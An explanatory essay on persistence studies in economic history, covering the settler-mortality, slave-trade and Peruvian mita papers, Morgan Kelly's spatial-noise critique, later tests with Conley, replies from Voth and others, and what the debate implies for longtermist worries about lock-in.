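# Persistence studies in economic history and what they imply for lock-in and longtermism

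## Three famous findings about the lasting effects of history, 2001 to 2010

Persistence studies are statistical papers in economic history that link an event or condition in a set of places, often centuries ago, to much later outcomes in the same places. Economists have used them to argue that colonial rule, the slave trades and forced labour still lower incomes generations after they ended. The findings also matter outside economic history, because they raise the question of whether present choices can shape the far future.

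That question matters a great deal to longtermists, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or in strong versions of the view, the main one. Many of them worry in particular about lock-in, in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time and hard to reverse. Some have cited persistence studies as evidence that actions can have very long-lasting effects, while critics of longtermism have cited the weaknesses of the same studies.

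"Persistence" can mean that an institution survives, as a legal code or a way of running a state may, or that it disappears but leaves consequences behind, such as a road that was never built or a habit of distrust. Survival resembles lock-in, but lingering consequences resemble it much less, because nothing holds them in place and later events can enlarge or reduce them.

### Regressions, standard errors and t statistics

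A persistence study tries to measure the lasting effect of a historical variable, called the treatment. Economists do this with a regression, which fits an equation that predicts an outcome, such as income per person, from the treatment and other characteristics of each place, called controls. The coefficient on the treatment is the average difference in outcome between places that differ by one unit of treatment but have the same values on the controls.

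Any such estimate is partly due to chance. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance, and the t statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if its t statistic is above about 2 or below about -2, because a value that far from zero would occur about one time in twenty if the treatment had no effect. This calculation assumes that the analyst has correctly counted how much independent evidence the places provide, an assumption that the economist Morgan Kelly criticized in 2019. Even a very high t statistic does not show that the treatment caused the outcome, and each of the three studies addresses that problem in its own way.

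### Settler mortality and colonial institutions

Countries with secure property rights are richer than countries without them, but rich countries can also afford better courts, and something else may cause both. In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) tried to isolate the effect of institutions on income in 64 former European colonies. They needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that affected institutions and affected present income only through them. They chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries.

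The argument is that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could expect to survive, and pressed for the institutions they knew from home. In Australia, for example, ex-convicts demanded jury trials and elected representation, and eventually got them. Few Europeans settled where they could expect to die, and in those places the colonial powers were more likely to set up "extractive states", whose purpose was to move resources to the coloniser. The Congo under King Leopold of Belgium is the extreme case. The last steps of the argument are that both kinds of institution outlasted independence, and that today's institutions affect how much people invest and therefore how much they earn.

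The annual death rate per 1,000 men was below 9 in Australia and New Zealand, 15 in the United States and about 2,000 in Nigeria. (The rate can pass 1,000 because the measure replaces each man who dies with a new arrival.) Acemoglu and colleagues measured present institutions with a commercial index of protection against expropriation, which runs from 0 to 10, averaged over 1985 to 1995. They measured income as GDP per person in 1995. They took the natural logarithms of mortality and income, so an increase of one unit in mortality means a death rate about 2.7 times as high.

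An instrumental-variable estimate has two stages. In the first, each extra unit of log mortality is associated with a score 0.61 points lower on the institutions index (standard error 0.13, t statistic about 4.7). In the second, each extra point on the index raises log income by 0.94 (standard error 0.16). Together, these estimates imply that one unit of log mortality lowers log income by about 0.57. If all of that effect passes through institutions, dividing 0.57 by 0.61 gives the effect of institutions on log income. The estimated effect is very large. Raising Nigeria's institutions to Chile's level would in the long run multiply Nigerian income by as much as seven, compared with an actual income gap of about elevenfold. Acemoglu and colleagues treat the sevenfold figure as an upper bound because part of the measured difference in institutions may be measurement error.

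The result depends on settler mortality affecting income today only through institutions. The most obvious objection is that disease may also affect income directly. If malaria killed settlers in 1830 and still makes workers ill now, the method wrongly attributes malaria's direct harm to institutions. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that malaria and yellow fever killed newcomers far more than adults who had grown up with them. Local troops serving with the British army in Bengal and Madras died at rates of 11 and 13 per 1,000, while British troops in the same places died at rates between 70 and 170. When they control for 1994 malaria levels, the estimated effect of institutions on income falls from 0.94 to 0.69 but remains significant. No test can prove the condition, though, because settler mortality may always affect income through a route that nobody has thought to measure.

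The first stage also weakens as the comparison becomes more local. Controlling for continent shrinks the mortality coefficient to −0.43 (standard error 0.17), and adding latitude shrinks it to −0.34 (standard error 0.18, t statistic 1.9). Within Africa, the link between mortality and the expropriation index is weaker still, and the estimated effect of institutions on income is no longer significant. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing large regions of the world, which differ in many ways besides coloniser mortality.

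The best-known criticism concerns the data. In a comment published under the original title, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, the economist Albouy (2012) objected that the original paper gave 36 of its 64 countries mortality rates from other countries, often on mistaken or conflicting evidence. In the original appendix, Bolivia, Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador, Guatemala, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all have a rate of 71, and Angola, Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon and Uganda all have 280. Albouy also argued that the paper combined rates for soldiers on campaign, soldiers in barracks, labourers and bishops in a way that favoured its hypothesis, even though these groups lived differently and soldiers die faster on campaign than in barracks. Once he corrected for these problems, the relationship between mortality and expropriation risk was no longer robust.

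In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2012), a reply that again kept the title, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson objected that Albouy had dropped all of Latin America and much of Africa, almost 60% of the sample, although plenty of information survives on European deaths there. They added that he had coded his variable for military campaigns inconsistently, and that modest corrections undid his result. When they limited the influence of extreme mortality rates, the relationship grew stronger. Both sides have a point. Discarding more than half of a sample of 64 will weaken almost any finding, but eight countries that share one death rate do not provide eight separate measurements. *Controversy over recently honored claims in the paper The colonial origins of comparative development* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, relays a report from the writer's colleague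 that many economists still doubt the data and the strength of the instrument. The writer had not looked into the case, so the post is evidence only that doubts continue.

The link in the chain most relevant to lock-in is from early institutions to present ones, and it does not depend on the mortality data. Acemoglu and colleagues regressed the modern expropriation index on constraints on the executive in 1900 and found a clear association, but the 1900 measure accounted for only 20% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation is surely noise, since the two measures capture different things and every territory that was still a colony in 1900 gets the lowest score. Even so, institutions in 1900 only loosely predicted institutions ninety years later.

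Acemoglu and colleagues offer three reasons why institutions might last. First, limits on government are hard to create, so a new elite that inherits them may keep them, while one that inherits an extractive state may prefer to exploit it. Second, each member of a small elite gains more from extraction than each member of a large one. Third, people who have invested under secure property rights will defend those rights. One example of a lasting institution is forced labour in Guatemala, which existed until 1945, more than a century after Spanish rule ended.

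This claim concerns institutions that themselves survive, over roughly one to four centuries. The oldest mortality records begin in 1604, but official colonial rule in most of Africa dates only from about 1885, so much of the sample is at the short end of that range. Acemoglu and colleagues also deny that colonial history fixes present institutions, citing Japan under the Meiji Restoration and South Korea in the 1960s as countries that improved their institutions and gained greatly.

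### The slave trades and African incomes

In *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades*, Nunn (2008) asked whether the African countries that lost the most people to the slave trades are poorer now, long after those trades ended. Between 1400 and 1900, four slave trades, across the Atlantic, the Sahara, the Red Sea and the Indian Ocean, took about 18 million people out of Africa, 12 million of them across the Atlantic.

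Nobody had figures for the number of captives taken from each country, so Nunn estimated them. Shipping records show how many people left each stretch of coast, but many of the captives came from further inland. Nunn therefore used records that name the ethnicity of enslaved people, such as sales registers, court papers and notices about runaways. For the Atlantic trade alone, these cover 80,656 people. If ships took 100,000 captives from a coastal country, and the ethnicity records showed four people from that country for every one from the country inland of it, he assigned 80,000 captives to the coastal country and 20,000 to the inland one. When he tested the method on people whose port and ethnicity are both known, it placed between 83% and 98% of them correctly.

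Nunn then divided each country's total slave exports by its land area, took logarithms, and regressed log income in 2000 on the result for 52 African countries. With controls for coloniser, geography, religion, legal origin and natural resources, the coefficient is −0.103 with a standard error of 0.034, which means that a country that exported twice as many slaves per square kilometre is about 7% poorer. Purely to illustrate what the coefficient would mean if it were causal, Nunn calculates that reducing slave exports by one standard deviation would raise income in a country with the average income of $1,249 by half, to $1,864. Exports were so uneven that one standard deviation is a nearly fiftyfold difference.

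Nunn presents evidence against the explanation that poor and disordered societies sold more slaves and simply stayed poor. Regions with denser populations in 1400, a rough sign of prosperity, tended to export more slaves. The Portuguese found a trading partner in the Kongo kingdom, which had a central government and a currency, while violent resistance limited the trade in Gabon. If the more prosperous places exported the most slaves, the plain regression understates the damage the trade did.

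As a further check, Nunn used four instruments, the distances from each country to the places where slaves were in demand in each of the four trades. He argues that the climate of the Caribbean and the mines of Brazil, not African conditions, determined where that demand lay. The estimates, between −0.20 and −0.29, are two or three times as large as those made without instruments, but they are fragile. Economists gauge the joint strength of a set of instruments with an F statistic and usually hope for 10 or more; Nunn's range from 1.8 to 4.6. In the version with full geographical controls and all 52 countries, the confidence interval that allows for weak instruments runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it rules out no effect size. A better argument for the instruments is that the same distances show no clear relationship with income outside Africa, where they should not matter.

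The way captives were taken may explain how a slave trade that ended by 1900 could affect incomes in 2000. Most captives came from raids between villages or states, and from kidnapping within communities. People needed weapons to protect themselves and could get them from Europeans in exchange for slaves, which fed further raids. Rulers also used false accusations to take captives through the courts. Nunn proposes that all this broke ties between villages, which kept wider ethnic identities from forming, and that it destroyed states or stopped them from growing. Countries with higher slave exports do have more ethnic division today and had less centralised states in the nineteenth century. He calls this part of the work exploratory, since 52 observations are too few to separate the mechanisms. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, 2011) later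 added a cultural channel. In survey data, people whose ethnic groups lost more members to the trades report less trust in relatives, neighbours and local government.

Nunn's claim concerns only the consequences of the slave trades, and it spans a century counted from their end or six centuries counted from their beginning. Unusually, the income gap between high-export and low-export countries was modest in the early 1950s and widened sharply after the late 1960s, when most of Africa had become independent. Nunn argues that weak precolonial states mattered less under colonial rule and much more once new governments had to rely on what was left of them. If he is right, the damage did not fade at a steady rate, and its size in any decade depended on events unrelated to the slave trades.

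### Forced labour in the Peruvian Andes

A common objection to comparing whole countries is that they differ in too many ways. Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) compares neighbouring districts instead. The mita was a system of forced labour. From 1573 to 1812, Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities to send one-seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This requirement applied equally to every community inside a fixed boundary and to none outside it.

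Such a line allows a regression discontinuity design, which compares places just on either side of a boundary that determined who received the treatment. If everything else changes smoothly across the line, a sudden jump in living standards there is the effect of the treatment. Much of the mita boundary follows the edge of the Andes, where altitude and population also change abruptly, so Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru that crosses the highlands. She found no significant difference across it in altitude, or in the taxes that Spanish officials thought local people could pay in 1572, just before the mita began. She left out the city of Cusco, whose wealth probably comes partly from its past as the Inca capital. Including it would have made the estimated effect larger.

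Dell reports that the mita lowers household consumption in its former districts by around 25% and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points, in a region where 40% of children are stunted. How firm these estimates are depends on how one controls for smooth variation in outcomes across the region. Dell did this in three main ways, fitting a curved surface in latitude and longitude, a curve in distance to Potosí, or a curve in distance to the mita boundary. The table gives her estimates, with standard errors in brackets, for districts within 100 km and within 50 km of the boundary. Consumption is in logarithms, and 0.08 for stunting means 8 percentage points.

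| Control for location | Consumption, 100 km | Consumption, 50 km | Stunting, 100 km | Stunting, 50 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude and longitude | −0.284 (0.198), t = −1.4 | −0.331 (0.219), t = −1.5 | 0.070 (0.043), t = 1.6 | 0.087 (0.048), t = 1.8 |
| Distance to Potosí | −0.337 (0.087), t = −3.9 | −0.329 (0.096), t = −3.4 | 0.080 (0.021), t = 3.8 | 0.078 (0.024), t = 3.3 |
| Distance to boundary | −0.277 (0.078), t = −3.6 | −0.224 (0.092), t = −2.4 | 0.073 (0.023), t = 3.2 | 0.064 (0.023), t = 2.8 |

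The estimates differ little from row to row. The standard errors roughly double when the control is latitude and longitude, and with that control no estimate in the table is significant at the 5% level. Dell attributes this to a shortage of data. The latitude and longitude surface has nine terms to fit, and the household survey reached only 52 districts within 50 km of the boundary. A very flexible surface can also fit a real jump at the boundary and so hide it. In all fourteen further specifications she tried, consumption is lower and stunting higher on the mita side.

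That consistency is some evidence for the result, but weaker evidence than it might appear, because the specifications for each outcome reuse the same districts, at most 71 for consumption and 289 for stunting. Dell prefers to control for latitude and longitude where there are enough data for a precise estimate. The reader has to choose between a precise estimate that assumes geography matters along one dimension and an imprecise estimate that assumes much less. Later criticism of the study depends on this choice.

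Dell used colonial and republican records to investigate the mechanism. Large estates with their own attached workers, called haciendas, competed with the state for labour, so Spanish policy kept them out of mita districts. In 1689 the average mita district had just one hacienda, about 11 fewer than it would have had without the mita. The difference was smaller by 1940 but still present. Dell argues that established landowners, who had secure property and good connections, lobbied for roads and organised the labour to build them. Today mita districts have about 30 metres less regional road per square kilometre, and their farmers are less likely to sell anything at market. Mita districts also lagged in literacy in 1876 and in years of schooling in 1940, but by 2001, after primary education had become nearly universal, Dell found only weak evidence of a gap in schooling.

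The consumption survey took place 428 years after the mita began and 189 years after it was abolished in 1812. The haciendas that grew up outside the mita's boundary are also gone, since Peru ordered their dissolution in 1969. The effect Dell found has therefore outlasted both institutions, and she attributes its persistence mainly to the road network.

Migration may also explain part of the mita's lasting effect. Men fled the mita, and Dell cites parish records from 1689 in which 52.5% of the inhabitants of 14 exempt districts descended from people whom Spain had assigned elsewhere, compared with 35% in 15 mita districts. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence of the effects of Peru's mining mita*, found a trace of this migration in modern surnames, with 47% fewer surnames in mita districts. Dell could not test whether the migrants were healthier or more able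 than those who stayed. If they were, their migration accounts for some of the gap at the boundary, and the gap overstates how much poorer the mita left the region as a whole.

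## Morgan Kelly's 2019 test against spatial noise

Persistence studies often report t statistics of four or more. The first stage of Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's study, for example, has one of about 4.7. Such values seemed too large to be explained by chance, even with selective reporting. A researcher who tries twenty versions of a regression can expect one of them to give a t statistic beyond 2 even if the treatment has no effect, and may then publish only that one. But by the usual calculation, a t statistic beyond 4 occurs by chance only about once in 16,000 regressions.

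In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Kelly (2019) accepted that argument but suspected that the standard errors were far too small, which would make the t statistics too large. He suspected this because these regressions compare places, and nearby places resemble each other, which economists call spatial autocorrelation. If ten adjacent districts have similar incomes because they share a climate and a market, the tenth adds little information to the first nine, but the usual formula treats all ten as independent observations.

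### Two rolling landscapes

Kelly explains the problem by imagining a map of a region that shows each town's average income as height above sea level. If neighbouring towns had nothing in common, the map would be jagged, with rich towns next to poor ones. In practice rich towns mostly have rich neighbours, so the landscape rolls gently. A second map, showing something unrelated from the past such as medieval heresy trials, also rolls gently because neighbouring towns resemble each other in that respect too.

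Each map has only a few large hills and hollows. By chance, the hills on one map often lie over the hills on the other, which gives a large positive t statistic, or over its hollows, which gives a large negative one. The regression then treats every town on a hill as separate evidence of a relationship, although the towns all reflect the same chance overlap of two hills.

To find out how often this happens, Kelly used spatial noise, computer-generated random data in which neighbouring places have similar values. He scattered 200 sites at random over a square with sides of length 1, generated two noise patterns independently, and regressed the values of one on the values of the other. Because the patterns are unrelated, only about 5% of such regressions would give a t statistic above 2 or below −2 if the t statistics were reliable.

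The results depend on the correlation range, the distance at which the correlation between two sites has fallen to about 0.14. On a map of modern Germany, which is roughly 600 km across, a range of 0.1 is 60 km. At a range of 0.01, the t statistics are almost reliable. At 0.1, about 20% of the regressions give a t statistic above 2, and the true threshold for significance at 5% is 2.8. At 0.3, or 180 km, nearly half exceed 2, a quarter exceed 3, and the true threshold is 5.5. By the usual calculation, chance would produce a value that large about four times in 100 million.

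Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of independent observations, so a threshold of 2.8 means that the 200 sites provide roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and a threshold of 5.5 means that they provide roughly as much as 25.

Economists have known since the 1970s that two unrelated series that drift slowly over time will often appear to be related. Müller and Watson (2024) proved in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* that strong spatial dependence has the same effect, and that the test statistics then grow without limit as the sample grows, so adding more places does not help. The risk extends beyond economic history. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) reviews the papers that five leading economics journals published in 2023 and finds that spatial correlation could affect a main result in 63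 of the 131 papers that used observational data.

### Clustered places and short cutoffs

Real places tend to cluster. Half of the world's capital cities are within 400 km of another capital, compared with one in eight if they were placed at random across the globe. Towns in a tight cluster are likely to have similar values of both variables, so the regression in effect compares a few clusters, which can easily correlate by chance. Kelly generated sites with the same degree of clustering as 229 German towns in a well-known study of Nazi party membership. With a correlation range of 0.3 times the width of the area, 55% of noise regressions gave a t statistic above 3, and the true 5% threshold rose from 5.5 to 9.9. When he used the real locations of historical African ethnic groups, noise with a range of about 1,000 km, roughly the width of Nigeria, gave a t statistic above 4.7 in a quarter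 of regressions.

Several of the studies had tried to correct for spatial autocorrelation with a method that the econometrician Timothy Conley introduced in 1999. An ordinary standard error accounts for each place's residual, the part of its outcome that the regression leaves unexplained, but not for any correlation between the residuals of different places. Conley's method adds the product of the residuals for each pair of places, but only for pairs closer together than a chosen cutoff distance. When neighbours have similar residuals, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

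With a short cutoff, the correction leaves out most of the pairs of observations that matter. One study of Africa, which is about 70 degrees across, used a cutoff of 3 degrees, and a study of the whole world used 500 km. The correction did not materially raise the standard errors in any of the papers Kelly examined. When he applied much longer cutoffs to his own noise regressions, the true 5% threshold fell to close to 2 for world capitals, but only to about 2.5 for German towns and 3 for African ethnic groups.

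A very long cutoff can also fail. In *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors*, Lehner (2026) ran noise regressions on the locations of 3,108 United States counties. When the noise had a range of about 320 km, 33% of uncorrected regressions were wrongly significant at the 5% level. A 25 km cutoff reduced this only to 30%, and a 2,500 km cutoff to 29%. A cutoff that matched the distance at which the residuals stopped resembling each other reduced it to 8%. The correction can therefore work much better than it did in the persistence literature, but only if the researcher measures that distance.

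### The Moran statistic and the noise tests

Kelly proposed a different check, which begins with the Moran statistic. This measures how far neighbouring places resemble each other in their residuals. If a regression has captured the geographical pattern in the outcome, the residuals should show no pattern on a map. Kelly compared each place with its five nearest neighbours, giving them equal weight. In that case the statistic reduces to

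I = Σ eᵢmᵢ / Σ eᵢ²

where eᵢ is the residual of place i, mᵢ is the average residual of its five nearest neighbours, and both sums run over all places. If high residuals lie next to high ones and low next to low, I is well above zero. If neighbours have nothing in common, it is close to zero. Kelly reports the result as a z score, the number of standard deviations by which I exceeds the value expected by chance, and treats a score above 2 as a warning sign. None of the papers he examined had reported a Moran statistic, as Kelly noted in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), a short column about the work.

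Kelly next replaces the treatment with spatial noise and reruns the regression many times. The share of runs in which noise explains the outcome better than the real treatment did is a rough estimate of the study's true significance level. Kelly then restores the treatment and replaces the outcome with noise. The treatment cannot have affected random numbers, so it should appear significant at the 5% level in about 5% of runs.

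Spatial noise gives each place a new value that is similar to its neighbours' values. Economists often run placebo tests by randomly shuffling the real data instead, but if Brazil receives Switzerland's income and Argentina receives Rwanda's, neighbours no longer resemble each other. Shuffling therefore removes the cause of the false results that the test is meant to detect.

Kelly had to decide how smooth to make the noise. For studies of the whole world, he reported results for ranges of 30, 60 and 90 degrees east to west, and half that north to south, partly because the pattern of national incomes in 2000 suggested a range between 20 and 80 degrees. He used shorter ranges for smaller regions. The choice matters for some studies. When he tested a well-known paper linking historical plough use to women's employment today, noise outperformed the plough in 2% of runs at a range of 30 degrees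 and in 15% at 90. Kelly describes himself as agnostic about the right values.

### Results for 27 papers

Kelly applied these checks to 27 persistence studies from four leading economics journals, including *Econometrica*, which published Dell's paper. He concluded that only about a quarter of the results were robust. He plots Moran scores for 23 regressions, of which 17 have scores above 2 and eight have scores above 10.

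Some of the failures are severe. A study of South America found that illiteracy today depends on distance from a historical Jesuit mission. In half of Kelly's runs, noise explained illiteracy better than distance from a mission did, and that distance "explained" pure noise at the 5% level in 74% of runs. Another study linked German towns' pogroms after the Black Death to their Nazi vote in 1928, and noise outperformed the pogroms in 53% of runs. (These figures, like those below, are for the middle of the ranges that Kelly tried.)

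However, a high Moran score did not always go with a poor result. The highest score, 32.8, belongs to a study of whether African ethnic groups divided by colonial borders suffer more violence. Noise outperformed the study's treatment variable in only 6% of runs, and the treatment explained noise in 5%, the expected rate. A high Moran score is therefore a reason to check a result but not enough to reject it. The figure of one quarter is approximate because Kelly set no numerical standard for robustness.

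### The three famous studies

Kelly's results for the three studies in the previous section differ a good deal.

| Regression tested | Moran z score | Noise outperforms treatment | Treatment significant at 5% when outcome is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, settler mortality and expropriation risk | 1.0 | under 1% of runs | 41% of runs |
| Nunn, slave exports and income | 0.1 | 1% of runs | 19% of runs |
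| Dell, mita and household consumption | not computed | not tested | 48% of runs |

Kelly tested the link in *Colonial Origins* between settler mortality and present institutions, with the highest death rates capped at 250 per 1,000. He did not test the further step from institutions to income. Noise almost never outperformed settler mortality, but settler mortality explained noise in 41% of runs, about eight times as often as it should. Kelly responds that the Moran statistic was extremely high in those runs but is low in the real regression, so a high value would normally have flagged a spurious result of this kind. This defence is reasonable, but a low value is less reassuring with 64 countries than with several hundred towns, because any remaining pattern is harder to detect in a small sample.

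Nunn's result did best of the three. Kelly tested the plain regression of income on slave exports, controlling only for the colonial power, so the test does not address the weakness of Nunn's instruments. Nunn and Wantchekon's later study of the slave trades and mistrust did worse. Its treatment explained noise in 51% of runs, and noise outperformed it in 7%.

The mita result looks much less secure. Kelly kept the real locations of Dell's households, replaced their consumption with noise of the same average and spread, and measured the gap across the old boundary. In 70% of runs, the gap was at least as large as the 28% gap Dell found (a coefficient of about −0.28 in logarithms). The gap could go in either direction, so about 35% of all runs should show consumption that much lower on the mita side. Kelly did not compute a Moran statistic for Dell's study, because it has many people at each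 site, and he did not replace the treatment with noise.

The regression Kelly used controls for location only by distance to the boundary, so it cannot remove smooth variation in income along the boundary. His simulation is therefore a reason to give more weight to Dell's less precise estimate, which controls for latitude and longitude. The simulation does not apply to her evidence on child stunting, which he did not test.

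### What the test leaves open

Kelly tested one leading regression from each paper, usually the first, which tends to have few or no controls. Later regressions may have less spatial autocorrelation, although adding controls usually also makes the treatment less significant. He did not examine the quality of the data or the proposed mechanisms, so a good result in his test does not help settle the dispute over settler mortality rates.

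He also insists that he did not set out to disprove any individual study. A treatment that performs no better than noise may still have had a large effect. If the plausible values of an effect run from −1 to 5, 4 is as likely as zero, and the data cannot show which is right. For most of the 27 papers, then, the evidence for persistence over centuries is much weaker than the t statistics implied, but this does not show that the past has little influence.

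The test was too lenient in one respect, because Kelly generated his noise without spatial trends. In any given run, Chad was as likely to be rich as Switzerland. Real incomes rise with distance from the equator, and noise with a similar trend would have matched them more often. Kelly left trends out to avoid having to choose them, and acknowledged that this made the noise perform worse. The omission matters most for the studies that did well in the test, including *Colonial Origins*, where controls for continent and latitude had already weakened the link between settler mortality and institutions. Conley and Kelly (2024), a successor paper also titled *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, added controls for such trends.

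## Later tests and replies, 2020 to 2026

The random data in Kelly's 2019 test had no broad geographical trends, but real incomes do. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly (2020) applied three basic checks for such trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. A trend can make the estimate itself wrong, whereas understated standard errors make it look more precise than it is. If income and the treatment both rise from south to north, the estimated effect of the treatment includes the whole gradient in income.

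In his 2019 test, Kelly had to choose how smooth to make the spatial noise, and the choice was arbitrary. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly (2021) instead estimated the smoothness of each study's treatment and generated noise to match. Few of the 20 studies he examined did much better than the noise. He also found that the available corrections to standard errors give very different results. For one study with an uncorrected t statistic of 2.5, the corrected values ranged from 0.9 to 2.5.

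Kelly wrote the next paper with Timothy Conley, who devised the distance-based correction that many persistence studies use. They circulated a version in October 2024 and published the paper in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025. It has the same title as Kelly's 2019 paper, which found about a quarter of 27 studies robust. Conley and Kelly applied a new method to 30 studies, and in the 2024 version only two remained significant at the 5% level.

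### Adding simple controls for location

Conley and Kelly took one leading regression from each study, with the full set of controls, and reported their results as p values. A p value is the probability of getting a t statistic at least as far from zero as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. A result with a p value below 0.05 is significant at the 5% level.

They began by adding simple controls for location without changing the original standard errors. For studies of the whole world, they controlled for distance from the equator and World Bank region. For studies of smaller areas, they used a curved surface in latitude and longitude. The median p value rose from 0.002 to 0.02, and ten of the 30 results were not significant at 5%. One of the ten is the finding by Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) that a region's technology in 1000 BC predicts its income today. Its p value rose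 from 0.002 to 0.83.

### The full method

The full method replaces these simple controls with more flexible ones. The regression becomes

yᵢ = βxᵢ + γ′zᵢ + δ′gᵢ + uᵢ

where yᵢ is the outcome in place i, xᵢ is the treatment, zᵢ stands for the study's original controls and uᵢ is whatever remains unexplained. The new element is gᵢ, a set of variables that describe where the place lies. The effect of interest is β.

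To build gᵢ, Conley and Kelly lay a coarse mesh over the map, from 3 by 3 up to 6 by 6. At each point of the mesh they place a tent-shaped surface that is highest there and falls to zero around it. Raising some tents and lowering others can approximate almost any smooth surface. A 6 by 6 mesh has 36 tents, too many for a study of 64 countries, so they condense the tents into composite variables and keep the number that best predicts the outcome after a penalty for each extra variable. For *Colonial Origins* they keep three, which account for 35% of the variation in property rights. For a study of literacy in nineteenth-century Prussia they keep 18, which account for 80%.

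Neighbouring places often still resemble each other after this step, so the standard errors also need correction. Conley and Kelly divide the map into a few very large clusters, usually four. Their calculation allows any correlation between places within a cluster and assumes only that the cluster averages are roughly independent. This is plausible for large compact clusters, because most places in them are far from any border, but much less so for small ones such as census tracts, where borders often separate neighbours. With four clusters, the data supply only four independent pieces of information about the size of the error, so a t statistic has to exceed 3.2 for significance at 5%. A value of 1.96, which would normally just about pass, has a p value of 0.14.

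Conley and Kelly choose the number of clusters using placebo treatments made of spatial noise matched to the real treatment, as in Kelly's 2021 paper. They start with six clusters and reduce the number until the placebos are significant at the 5% level in no more than 8% of runs. In the original regressions, the placebos were significant in a median of 27% of runs.

A last check uses synthetic outcomes, which resemble the noise outcomes of 2019 but also follow the geographical trend in the real outcome. Only one of the 30 real results beat the synthetic ones at the 5% level, with a p value of 0.047.

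Two results remained significant at 5% in the main test. One links the intensity of the Spanish Inquisition to local income, and the other links trust to folktales in which tricksters are punished. Two more are significant at 10% with large clusters throughout. Conley and Kelly also identify six studies in which ordinary standard errors, which make no allowance for spatial autocorrelation, seem adequate once the location variables are included. Using ordinary errors for those six adds a third result significant at 5%, from Nunn's study of the slave trades.

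### The three famous studies again

The table gives p values for the three studies at each stage. The last two columns both include the flexible location variables and differ only in their standard errors.

| Study | Original regression | Simple location controls | Full controls, ordinary errors | Full controls, large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, settler mortality and property rights | under 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
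| Nunn, slave exports and income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Dell, mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | under 0.01 | 0.19 |

As in 2019, the test of *Colonial Origins* covers only the link from settler mortality to present institutions, but the estimated effect of institutions on income depends on that link. Adding the location variables shrinks the estimate of the link by more than half. The result is then not significant even with ordinary standard errors, which Conley and Kelly consider adequate in this case.

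Nunn's result does best of the three, as it did in 2019. It passes with simple location controls, and placebo treatments and synthetic outcomes confirm that p value. In the full version, Conley and Kelly consider the ordinary standard errors adequate because the residuals show no spatial pattern and placebo treatments are significant in only 6% of runs, so the relevant p value is probably 0.09 rather than 0.24. They also added a control for malaria, so the rise from 0.022 is not due to location alone. Fifty-two countries is a small sample for six location variables and malaria in addition to Nunn's own controls. Nunn and Wantchekon's study of mistrust does much worse, with a p value of 0.58 under large clusters.

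The mita differs in that its loss of significance under simple location controls probably comes from a larger standard error rather than a smaller gap, as in Dell's own estimates with latitude and longitude. With the flexible controls, the mita looks highly significant under ordinary standard errors, but neighbouring households' residuals are still strongly alike, so those standard errors are too small. With large clusters, the p value depends on the number of clusters. An appendix gives 0.19 with three, 0.12 with four and 0.06 with five, although the main table gives 0.19 for four. None of these is significant at 5%, but together they suggest that the data measure the gap poorly, rather than that it has disappeared. Conley and Kelly did not test Dell's evidence on child stunting.

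### Replies from defenders of the literature

The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth, whose work on medieval pogroms and Nazi voting is among the studies Kelly tested, answered the 2019 paper at length. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, concluded that most of the problem Kelly had identified was "a myth". He objected mainly that Kelly tested each paper's first regression, when later regressions in the same papers already deal with much of the spatial pattern.

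Voth's main example is Becker and Woessmann (2009), who argue that Protestant counties in Prussia were more literate because Protestants had to read the Bible. In the first regression, noise outperforms the Protestant share of the population in 56% of runs. With the study's full controls, including indicators for 35 districts, noise outperforms it in 1% of runs. Voth also objected that Kelly had used only one of the five outcomes in the pogrom study. For another of them, attacks on synagogues in 1938, noise outperforms medieval pogroms in 2% of runs.

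Voth was right that the choice of regression matters. The link between pogroms and the Nazi vote had looked very weak in 2019, but it had a p value of 0.07 when Conley and Kelly later used the regressions with full controls. The Prussian result is less reassuring. The estimate falls by only about a sixth when the location variables are added, but its residuals remain very strongly patterned, and with large clusters the p value is 0.12. Fuller controls answer part of the 2019 critique but don't make the original standard errors reliable. Voth's complaint about outcomes still applies, since Conley and Kelly again tested one regression per paper.

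Voth also argued that the standard distance-based correction is enough. Lehner's simulations support that only when the cutoff distance suits the data, and Conley himself now prefers large clusters where spatial dependence is very strong. In the most extreme case, called a spatial unit root, a variable varies across the map with no tendency to return to an average. Müller and Watson showed that clustered errors, regional indicators and distance-based corrections can all fail in this case.

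Defenders of the literature have since helped other researchers apply Müller and Watson's tests and corrections. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) provides software that implements them and a guide for applied researchers. Two of the three had a direct stake in the dispute, Sascha Becker through the Prussian study and Voth through the study of pogroms. They acknowledge at the start of their abstract that spatial unit roots can produce spurious results. They demonstrate the software on the same modern data that Müller and Watson used, so their guide does not settle which persistence studies hold up under the tests and corrections.

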